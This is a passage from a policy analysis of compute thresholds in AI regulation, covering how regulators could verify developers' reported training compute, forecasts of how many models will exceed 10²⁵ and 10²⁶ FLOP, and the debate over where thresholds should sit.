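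Anthropic is trying to depend less on companies that sell it compute while also owning shares in it and competing with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic still owns very little compute. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

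Long leases make the distinction between owning and renting less clear. Under a five-year lease, Anthropic could control a TPU for much of the chip's working life while another company legally owned it. Epoch has so far assigned every TPU to Google, but plans to revisit that rule as Broadcom begins to supply TPUs directly to Anthropic. If Epoch assigned the leased chips to Anthropic, Anthropic could go from almost no chips on the list of owners to being one of the larger owners, even if it used the same chips as before.

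## How reported compute figures can be checked

Epoch AI estimates developers' capacity from outside because most publish little about it. A regulator can ask developers directly, but then needs a way to check their answers.

Suppose Harrow, the invented firm, tells a regulator that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold in the three state laws. Records of that training run can support the claim. If Harrow also says it trained no other large model, the regulator needs evidence about every chip Harrow could have used to check this. The regulator would have to know Harrow's total compute and the purpose of each job to check a claim that 20 per cent of it went to research and half to serving customers.

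The claim about how compute is divided is the hardest to check because it depends on the other claims. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors must confirm both that the compute they can see follows the reported division and that there is no compute they can't see. The figure for a declared run has a milder version of the same problem, since part of the training may have happened on chips missing from the records.

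| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The chips, hours and purpose of each job | Jobs the developer left out or described wrongly |
| Cloud bills and customer records | The chip-hours a customer bought | What the customer did with them, and any chips elsewhere |
| Chip sales | Who bought the hardware | Who rents it, and for what |
| Electricity use | The most computation a site could have done | How the site divided it between jobs |
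| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Small sites, and the work inside large ones |
| Records made on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Which model the operations were for |
| Inspectors | Whether equipment and sampled jobs match the records | Sites the inspectors don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Whatever employees don't know or don't report |

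### Comparing the developer's own figures

A developer's logs are the most detailed evidence of a training run, but the developer controls them. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of the compute used in the same run. If the two estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, or contradicted other facts the developer had disclosed, the regulator would treat this as evidence of non-compliance.

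Allowing estimates to differ by a factor of ten is too lenient near a threshold. Estimates of 9 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP differ by less than a factor of six but fall on opposite sides of the EU's limit. Honest estimates have usually agreed within a factor of about two, so a regulator could reasonably question a gap well below a factor of ten.

The regulator could also estimate training compute itself from the electricity used. Suppose Harrow declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained on H100s and documents 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At Epoch's figure of 1,453 watts per H100, that is enough electricity for 13.8 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold.

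Harrow's declared figure could still be accurate. It implies a utilisation of 18 per cent, a little below the usual range, but that rises to 24 per cent if the electricity figure includes 30 per cent extra for cooling. To find out, the regulator would have to ask what the electricity figure covers and see the utilisation measurements. Under the AI Act, a provider that doesn't know its energy use may also estimate it from the computing resources used. The comparison is then circular, because the electricity figure is derived from the compute figure it is supposed to check.

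Erben and colleagues consider this kind of comparison highly feasible in the EU, where providers must already document the inputs. They concede that it cannot detect a developer that has falsified its records consistently. To detect that, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

A declared total can also be checked against plans made before training. The study recommends that a developer notify the Commission when it commits chips to pre-training, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run begins. By then the developer knows how many chips it will use, what utilisation to expect, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. If Harrow planned a run of at least 60 days and later declared a total that its chips could have reached in 20, it would have to explain the difference. There might be a good explanation, such as a fault that stopped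 the run early. But to make a false total fit the plan, Harrow would have had to falsify the plan months in advance.

### What a site's electricity can prove

Electricity use can put an upper limit on a developer's compute even if the regulator knows nothing about the model. Take a data centre that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers, not counting cooling, and has only H100s:

100,000,000 watts / 1,453 watts ≈ 69,000 H100s

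At 40 per cent utilisation, using the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the site's total over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) is:

69,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If Harrow declared 10²⁷ FLOP from 90 days at this site, the regulator would know that something was wrong, because the figure is above the site's limit. But a developer near a threshold has a reason to declare too little. Checking against the limit would not reveal a declaration of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP as false if the true total were 1.5 × 10²⁶, because both figures are below it.

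The site may also serve customers. The table is based on the assumption that the chips are equally busy and draw the same power in both kinds of work.

| Training's share of the site's work | Serving customers | Training compute in 90 days | State threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Below |
| 60% | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above |
| 100% | None | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above |

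The electricity meter reading is the same in every row, so the regulator could not confirm Harrow's declared figure without knowing how much of the site's work was training.

Training models and serving customers do not draw power in exactly the same way. Ansari notes that large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for a long time, which could help identify them, but that no published study has measured how often this method mistakes other work for training. Ansari's example is BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. This is weak evidence about a site several hundred times larger that trains models and serves customers at once.

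The upper limit also depends on the chips. The same 100 megawatts would power about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which could perform 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at the same utilisation, or 5.6 × 10²⁶ at 60 per cent. To rule out a large training run, a regulator has to assume the fastest plausible hardware and the highest plausible utilisation. On those assumptions, it could rule out 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days only for a site below about 18 megawatts, compared with 47 megawatts for the H100 site.

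### Cloud companies as record keepers

A cloud company bills customers for chip time, so it has a reason to record every hour, and customers have a reason to dispute hours they didn't get. A bill that both sides have accepted is therefore better evidence than a developer's own log. There are also few companies to ask, since five own most of the world's AI compute.

According to Ansari, these companies already record the type and number of chips, the hours, the network connections, the power draw and the data traffic. Ansari rates methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records are rated "currently deployable", which means that working prototypes or commercial systems exist.

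Bills are less informative under long contracts with minimum payments, such as Anthropic's, because they show how much compute the developer reserved. The regulator would need usage records to find out how much the developer used.

Chip-hours alone give an upper limit, as electricity use does. Erben and colleagues would also ask the cloud company what type of work the customer did. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks probably trained a large model. Software can provide more evidence by measuring how heavily each chip uses its memory and processing units.

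In tests on data from an MIT supercomputer, such software identified AI training across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. It may still produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 200 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It finds 190 of the training runs but also flags 490 other jobs, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are correct. A regulator could discard most of the false alarms by looking only at the largest jobs.

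Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Ansari therefore rates it as deployable now with cooperative customers, but only as "near-term" with customers who might do this, meaning that it still needs further engineering but no basic research.

Cloud records are also weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as with Google and Google DeepMind, or SpaceX and SpaceXAI. An ordinary bill is credible because the supplier and the customer have opposing interests, which these pairs lack.

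### When a customer uses several providers

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. However, each company sees only its own part of a customer's work. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If the first warning came at 35 million hours and Harrow bought 23.4 million from each of three companies, none of them would issue a warning.

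Developers use several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, as Anthropic does with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so someone has to collect the records and add them up. This requires every cloud company to identify its customers in the same way, including the parent company of any subsidiary. Otherwise, three accounts that belong to Harrow will look like three small customers.

Banks have similar duties, known as "know your customer" rules. Ansari rates these rules as near-term for compute, since the checks are simple but providers would find it hard to coordinate. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also record who owns a large customer and what it plans to use the chips for. The regulator could then compare the large customers with the developers that have notified it of a model.

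Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect when a developer has divided or altered its work to avoid regulation. Their method relies on what cloud companies can realistically observe, so it does not help with chips a developer owns.

About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would need help from other governments, above all the United States, or would have to enforce EU law against companies abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in the meantime, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records and submits them as proof. An honest developer would find this easy. A developer could decline without breaking any rule, but the Commission could then look at its figures more closely.

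### The US rule on foreign customers

The US export control agency, BIS, introduced customer checks for some data centres in November 2026, but for a different purpose. Its rule is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips through foreign data centres. Chip suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers come from China or certain other countries (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

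A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give such customers more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also used in its diffusion rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates this limit to about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach even 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is far stricter than any training threshold now in law.

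ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. It requires exporters to report monthly on certain shipments to American-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil, which should help the government know where chips are. But no developer has to report the compute used for a model, and BIS does not have to check such a figure. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

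### Finding training runs that nobody declared

A regulator looking for an undeclared run has to start with the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten review methods for enforcing international agreements and ask how small a data centre can be before each method fails. Unlike Ansari, they do not rate how soon a method could be ready. They also leave aside legal and commercial obstacles.

Chip sales are a good starting point for checking reported compute because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that this would remain workable even if thresholds fell.

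Chips sold before such a scheme began are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. (These numbers match Epoch's totals in H100 equivalents, so they are probably not counts of physical chips.) Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

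The location of compute can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites. A government could locate more by using building permits, informants and its own satellites.

Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above 10 megawatts, which they equate to about 10,000 H100e. By Epoch's figure for the power an H100 needs, 10 megawatts would run closer to 6,900. Either way, satellite images are much more useful for enforcing the American thresholds than the European one. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 10-megawatt site with 6,900 H100s would need about 14 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about six weeks to reach 10²⁵.

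There are many more buildings to check below 10 megawatts, and they look more like ordinary buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect small hidden sites to be the hardest to police.

Employees can reveal what satellites miss, because someone has to install the chips and run the training. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* includes whistleblower protection among its options for this reason. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties. But small sites have few employees who could come forward, and a regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether there was anything to report.

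### Records from the hardware

A chip could keep its own count of the operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. Ansari thinks regulators could adapt the counters for cooperative companies, but that they are the weakest option against a company determined to mislead.

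Two other designs would make the count harder to alter. In one, the manufacturer builds thousands of small security circuits into the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. In the other, a separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. A single processor is easier to protect, but if someone defeats it, the whole count is lost. Nobody has yet measured how much this design would slow the chip down.

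Ansari says these methods require research and development. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, that point would come between 2031 and 2034. Methods that prove mathematically which training took place are also among the least mature, although a treaty between rival states would need them most.

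Even if the regulator had a reliable count of operations, someone would still have to link each chip's count to a particular model and decide whether the work belongs in that model's training total. Electricity meter readings have the same problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the recording equipment outside the chips. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would calculate a "hash" of the passing data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for some of the original data and check that it produces the recorded hash. This would prevent the operator from substituting different data later, and the auditor would not have to read everything. The hashes alone would not show what the chips did with the data.

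### What inspectors can add

Inspectors can count chips, compare the count with purchase records, and see how the chips are connected. They can also repeat part of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters during training, and inspectors start from one copy, run the stated code on the stated data, and check that the result matches the next copy. If a few randomly chosen parts of the run match, inspectors have good evidence that the declared run took place, but they can't rule out another run on different chips.

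Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors with permanent access, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic could keep registered data centres within an agreement. They rely on being able to shut a data centre down as a last resort if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, which seems to reconcile their view with Ansari's low rating for on-chip records. A shutdown can stop a forbidden training run, but it does not help a regulator decide whether last year's total was 9 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

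Ansari compares the task to nuclear inspection, where equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with it.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for checking how a company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving chips from research that makes models more capable to other work, such as serving customers. Outsiders could believe a company's claim to have done this only if someone checked it.

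Under the plan, each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours, so a developer would log its use of rented chips as well as any it owns. Dean and Larsen write about AI companies in general, and separately discuss how the slowdown could apply only to frontier companies. A law based on their plan would therefore need its own test for which companies it covers, which could be a compute threshold.

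The company would record every job in the database, with the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, it would add who started the job, the code and the datasets. For jobs that serve customers, it would add the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results are later used for training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours (H100e-hours).

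Next, software and employees would decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training, experiments, data generation and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. They acknowledge many borderline cases. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

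Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen add 64 per cent and 2 per cent to get 66 per cent for capabilities. In their example of a company that has slowed down, this figure falls to 20 per cent.

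The company would publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates between chips and an error estimate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

The random sample can reveal mislabelled work even when it makes up a small share of the category. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category went on capabilities, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time. If the share were 2 per cent, a single sample would include one 45 per cent of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one. These figures assume that the descriptions are honest and that readers can recognise capabilities research.

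AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids part of this problem. It would require each company to spend a minimum share of its total compute, such as 25 per cent, on safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors.

### The 6 per cent error

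Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their plan is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to get around it. They worry most about outside compute that the logs omit and capabilities work that the company classifies as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if the pressure is strong.

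The 6 per cent figure is a projection for a proposed system, so it is weaker evidence than an error rate measured in real audits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

A 6 per cent error would matter little in a report on how a company divides its compute, but a lot in enforcing a training threshold. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's (1.74 million H100e), it would leave about 104,000 H100e in doubt. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 days.

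The disclosure also does not give a total for any one model. If Harrow used 100,000 H100e and devoted 64 per cent of that capacity to capabilities work, it would have had about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that work in a fortnight. It could have used this on one model or on a thousand small experiments. An auditor could find out from the underlying logs by adding up all the jobs that belonged to the same model, but could not tell from the published percentages.

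### Privacy and trade secrets

Better checks usually require more sensitive information. A bill shows how many chips a developer rented and when, so a competitor who saw it might guess that a new model was coming. Detailed measurements of the chips can reveal something about the model's design. The logs that Dean and Larsen want would contain code, datasets and some customers' conversations, which would also make them attractive to thieves.

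Some business customers pay for the developer not to keep their conversations. For these customers, Dean and Larsen propose logging only details such as the account, model and number of tokens, not the text. This protects the customer but leaves the auditor with less evidence that the customer was a genuine outsider and that the work was what the company reported.

Cloud companies are not ideal holders of detailed information about their customers' computing jobs, because several of them compete with those customers. Google sells compute to Anthropic and also develops its own models. A rule requiring Google to study Anthropic's jobs in detail could give it information about a competitor that it should not have. Counting chip-hours is much less intrusive, which is a good reason to start with bills and ask for more only when they do not match the reported compute.

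An independent auditor could see the sensitive records and publish only its conclusions. AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors access similar to that of a senior employee. The developer would have to trust the auditor with its secrets. The public would also have to trust the auditor, which might depend on the developer for its fees.

### What regulators can demand

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the computing resources used for training, the training time, the model's design, and its known or estimated energy use. It must give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The main exception is for providers of open-source models without systemic risk.

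A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must send the Commission information showing that it does. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request further documents and information from providers, whether or not they have declared a model above the threshold. This power matters most when a provider reports a figure just below the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives false information. It can also arrange its own evaluation of a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. An evaluation can show what the model can do, but is a poor way to measure its training compute.

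These powers apply to providers and do not include a general right to inspect data centres. Erben and colleagues expect that obtaining records from cloud companies would be legally difficult. The Commission can therefore demand everything it needs to check whether a provider's figures are consistent with one another, but it has much less power to check them against evidence from third parties.

The three American state laws appear to have no specific procedure for checking a compute figure. A state could investigate a company and seek its records through the courts, but it would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Dean and Larsen want companies to include their compute disclosures in the risk frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, so that misreporting could have legal consequences. They see this as a first step towards stronger penalties, such as those for false financial statements.

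Illinois's yearly audits of large frontier developers, which start in 2028, come closest to an outside check, but a company decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. If Harrow's true total were 1.2 × 10²⁶ but it reported 9 × 10²⁵, it would not hire an auditor who might notice the mistake.

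## How well compute separates frontier developers from others

A compute threshold can cover the wrong companies even if compute is measured accurately. Training runs keep growing, so a threshold that only the leading developers passed when legislators set it will later cover many others. Training methods also keep improving, so a developer can build a capable model and stay below the threshold.

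### How many models pass each limit

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the EU and US compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It also cites Epoch AI's counts of publicly available models for April 2025.

| Training compute | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
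| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute the world will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assume that 40 per cent of it goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30 per cent for 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90 per cent of training compute.

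The growth rate is a compromise between two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give the lower estimate three times as much weight, and admit that this choice is subjective.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Epoch projects the size of that run and the number of models released each year, then draws models at random from the historical spread of sizes. It repeats this for three scenarios:

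| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending on the largest cluster levels off at about $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more developers train very large models | About 80 | 528 |

If Epoch's median count grows by a steady percentage between those two dates, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028. That is above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but within their interval. Both teams rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The latest counts in both works are too early to test either forecast. They date from spring 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok-3, the first model in the database above 10²⁶ FLOP.

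The number of models above a fixed compute limit grows at an increasing rate because a few models are always near the maximum size and many more are smaller. At first only the largest run exceeds the limit, but a few years later many models below the new maximum exceed it too.

A regulator could face more or fewer models than these forecasts suggest. Kumar and Manning's count includes models that developers release only in China and image generators that the EU might not treat as general-purpose, but it leaves out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it. Epoch counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built from as one, because R1 did not need a new pre-training run. Both forecasts also omit models that aren't notable enough for the database. This omission matters most far below the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but only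 156 of them were notable.

The number of developers is harder to forecast than the number of models. Kumar and Manning use the largest run's share of all training compute as a rough measure of concentration. If that run uses half of a year's total, at most two developers can train at that size that year, while a share of 5 per cent leaves room for up to 20. They expect more developers to train at the largest scale in coming years, but the 81 models could come from a few companies releasing many each or from a much wider group.

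### The dispute over 10²⁵

After Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked its compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post of 17 October. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

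Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that safety rules have fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb more easily than small ones.

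His figure for the leading models is plausible. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, that gives about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026. The chips OpenAI is estimated to have had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days if the company had used them all for one run. When EU negotiators chose the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 2023, the largest model had used only about five times that much compute.

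His conclusion about start-ups depends on the rest of the test, which neither news item mentions. Anthropic's June framework adds a financial threshold of more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The draft probably keeps this threshold, but Baker Botts attributes it only to the framework, and the drafters could have changed it.

If they kept it, a start-up with a 10²⁵ FLOP model, $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would have no obligations. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a run of that size cost only $7 million, so a firm could pass the compute threshold and still be far below either money threshold. Sacks did write "eventually", and a firm whose $60 million in AI revenue doubled every year would pass $500 million in just over three years, but it would hardly be small by then.

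The objection has more force against the EU AI Act, which uses the same number but has no money test to exempt a start-up.

Anthropic's public reply did not address the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the four main criticisms concerned the bill's effect on state laws, the government's power to block a model, the level of harm needed to use that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's security incidents. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his statement at length. Cimino offered to reconsider the "risk thresholds", but he meant the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in damage. The Russian news item *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) dates the statement to 18 October and says Anthropic had not yet produced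 a final text.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself, and of harming start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Both sides have something to gain. Venture capitalists make money when start-ups grow and lose money when rules reach start-ups. Anthropic would be subject to the law it is drafting, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But a test that covers Anthropic and exempts its small rivals is poorly suited to burdening them.

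Several safety advocates quoted in thezvi's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspect instead that the draft is meant to protect Anthropic from the government by making it hard to halt a model. They include Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wrote the case for entity-based regulation with Ball and called the bill "astonishingly bad".

### Why a fixed number drifts

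As compute budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, while better training methods let capable models fall below it. Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year when only the most advanced model exceeds it. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold soon covers models far behind the leaders. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a later model can match the one that worried the legislators while staying well below the threshold.

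| Years after the limit was set | Limit that keeps the same distance from the largest run | Compute needed for the original model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, the two figures differ by a factor of about 190. A regulator who wants to track the leading developers has to raise the threshold, while one concerned about a particular ability, such as helping design a biological weapon, has to lower it. Sacks assumes that the law should track the leading developers. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, which is a reason to start with a low threshold.

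Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. In a 2024 paper on language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Over two years, the compute for a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval and to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the fast end, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

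The average efficiency gain may not apply to every ability. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. The leading developers also use the more efficient methods, so the largest training runs should still tend to produce the most capable models. Efficiency gains therefore make compute less reliable mainly for judging whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability, and less so for identifying the leading developers.

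Correcting the drift requires someone with the power to change the threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 10²⁶ limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as deliberately high, so that it covers only frontier models, not routine commercial ones. If 81 models exceed it by the end of 2028, as forecast, the limit would no longer cover only frontier models, and Congress would have to approve any new definition. A regulator with power to act alone could move faster, but it would still have to decide which of the two drifts to correct.

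### What training totals miss

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a very large training run without adding that run to its own total. Suppose a large laboratory trains a teacher model with 10²⁷ FLOP. Harrow, the invented firm, then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private data generated by the teacher. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, generating them takes another 10²⁴ FLOP.

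The EU would count 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student, about a quarter of its threshold and less than a third of 1 per cent of the compute behind the teacher. The student will probably be worse than the teacher at many things, but it could be much better than a model Harrow trained with the same compute and no teacher. The EU's count doesn't reflect that advantage.

Counting all of the teacher model's compute would be too broad, because a student project that trained a tiny model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would exceed every threshold in force. A separate, lower threshold for distilled models, like the one in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, avoids this problem, but the regulator would have to find out where the training data came from, which is harder than counting operations.

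The training total also excludes compute spent when a model is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, or tries a problem a thousand times and keeps the best attempt, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a thousand times more. On tasks where software can check the answer, such as programming, the extra attempts can greatly improve results.

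A model just below the threshold could therefore do the work of a larger one for any user who can pay for the extra computation. The developer may not know this is happening, particularly if it has published the model's parameters.

Kumar and Manning assume that from 2027 the share of AI compute used for inference, experiments and purposes other than training models for release will rise from 60 to 70 per cent. If they are right, training totals will leave out a growing share of the compute developers use.

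### How far the filter argument goes

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, treat passing the threshold only as a reason to look more closely, so for them it doesn't matter much if some models above it turn out to be harmless.

That answers Sacks well when the first duty is light, because a small company can notify a regulator and run a set of tests at modest cost. It works less well in the EU, where a provider above 10²⁵ FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission accepts its argument for an exception.

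The regulator also needs enough staff to examine models closely. If the number of models above 10²⁵ grew from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, the average increase would be 37 a year, with more in the later years. Above 10²⁶, the average would be about 22 a year. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates the numbers may not build the capacity to apply its own rules.

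A compute threshold misses a distilled model that falls below it, even if the threshold is described as a filter. The European Commission could still designate such a model, but the American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone.

### Other ways to choose the developers

A regulator could set the limit relative to the largest training run to date, so that it would rise as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning find that a median of 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. These are yearly counts, whereas their figures of 165 and 81 are cumulative. Over four years, the relative limit would cover about 60 models, not far below 81.

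The stable median also depends on the assumption that developers will keep dividing training compute between larger and smaller models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch uses a similar measure in its scenarios, the number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For 2030, the figure is 11 in the median scenario, 3 in the conservative one and 56 in the aggressive one.

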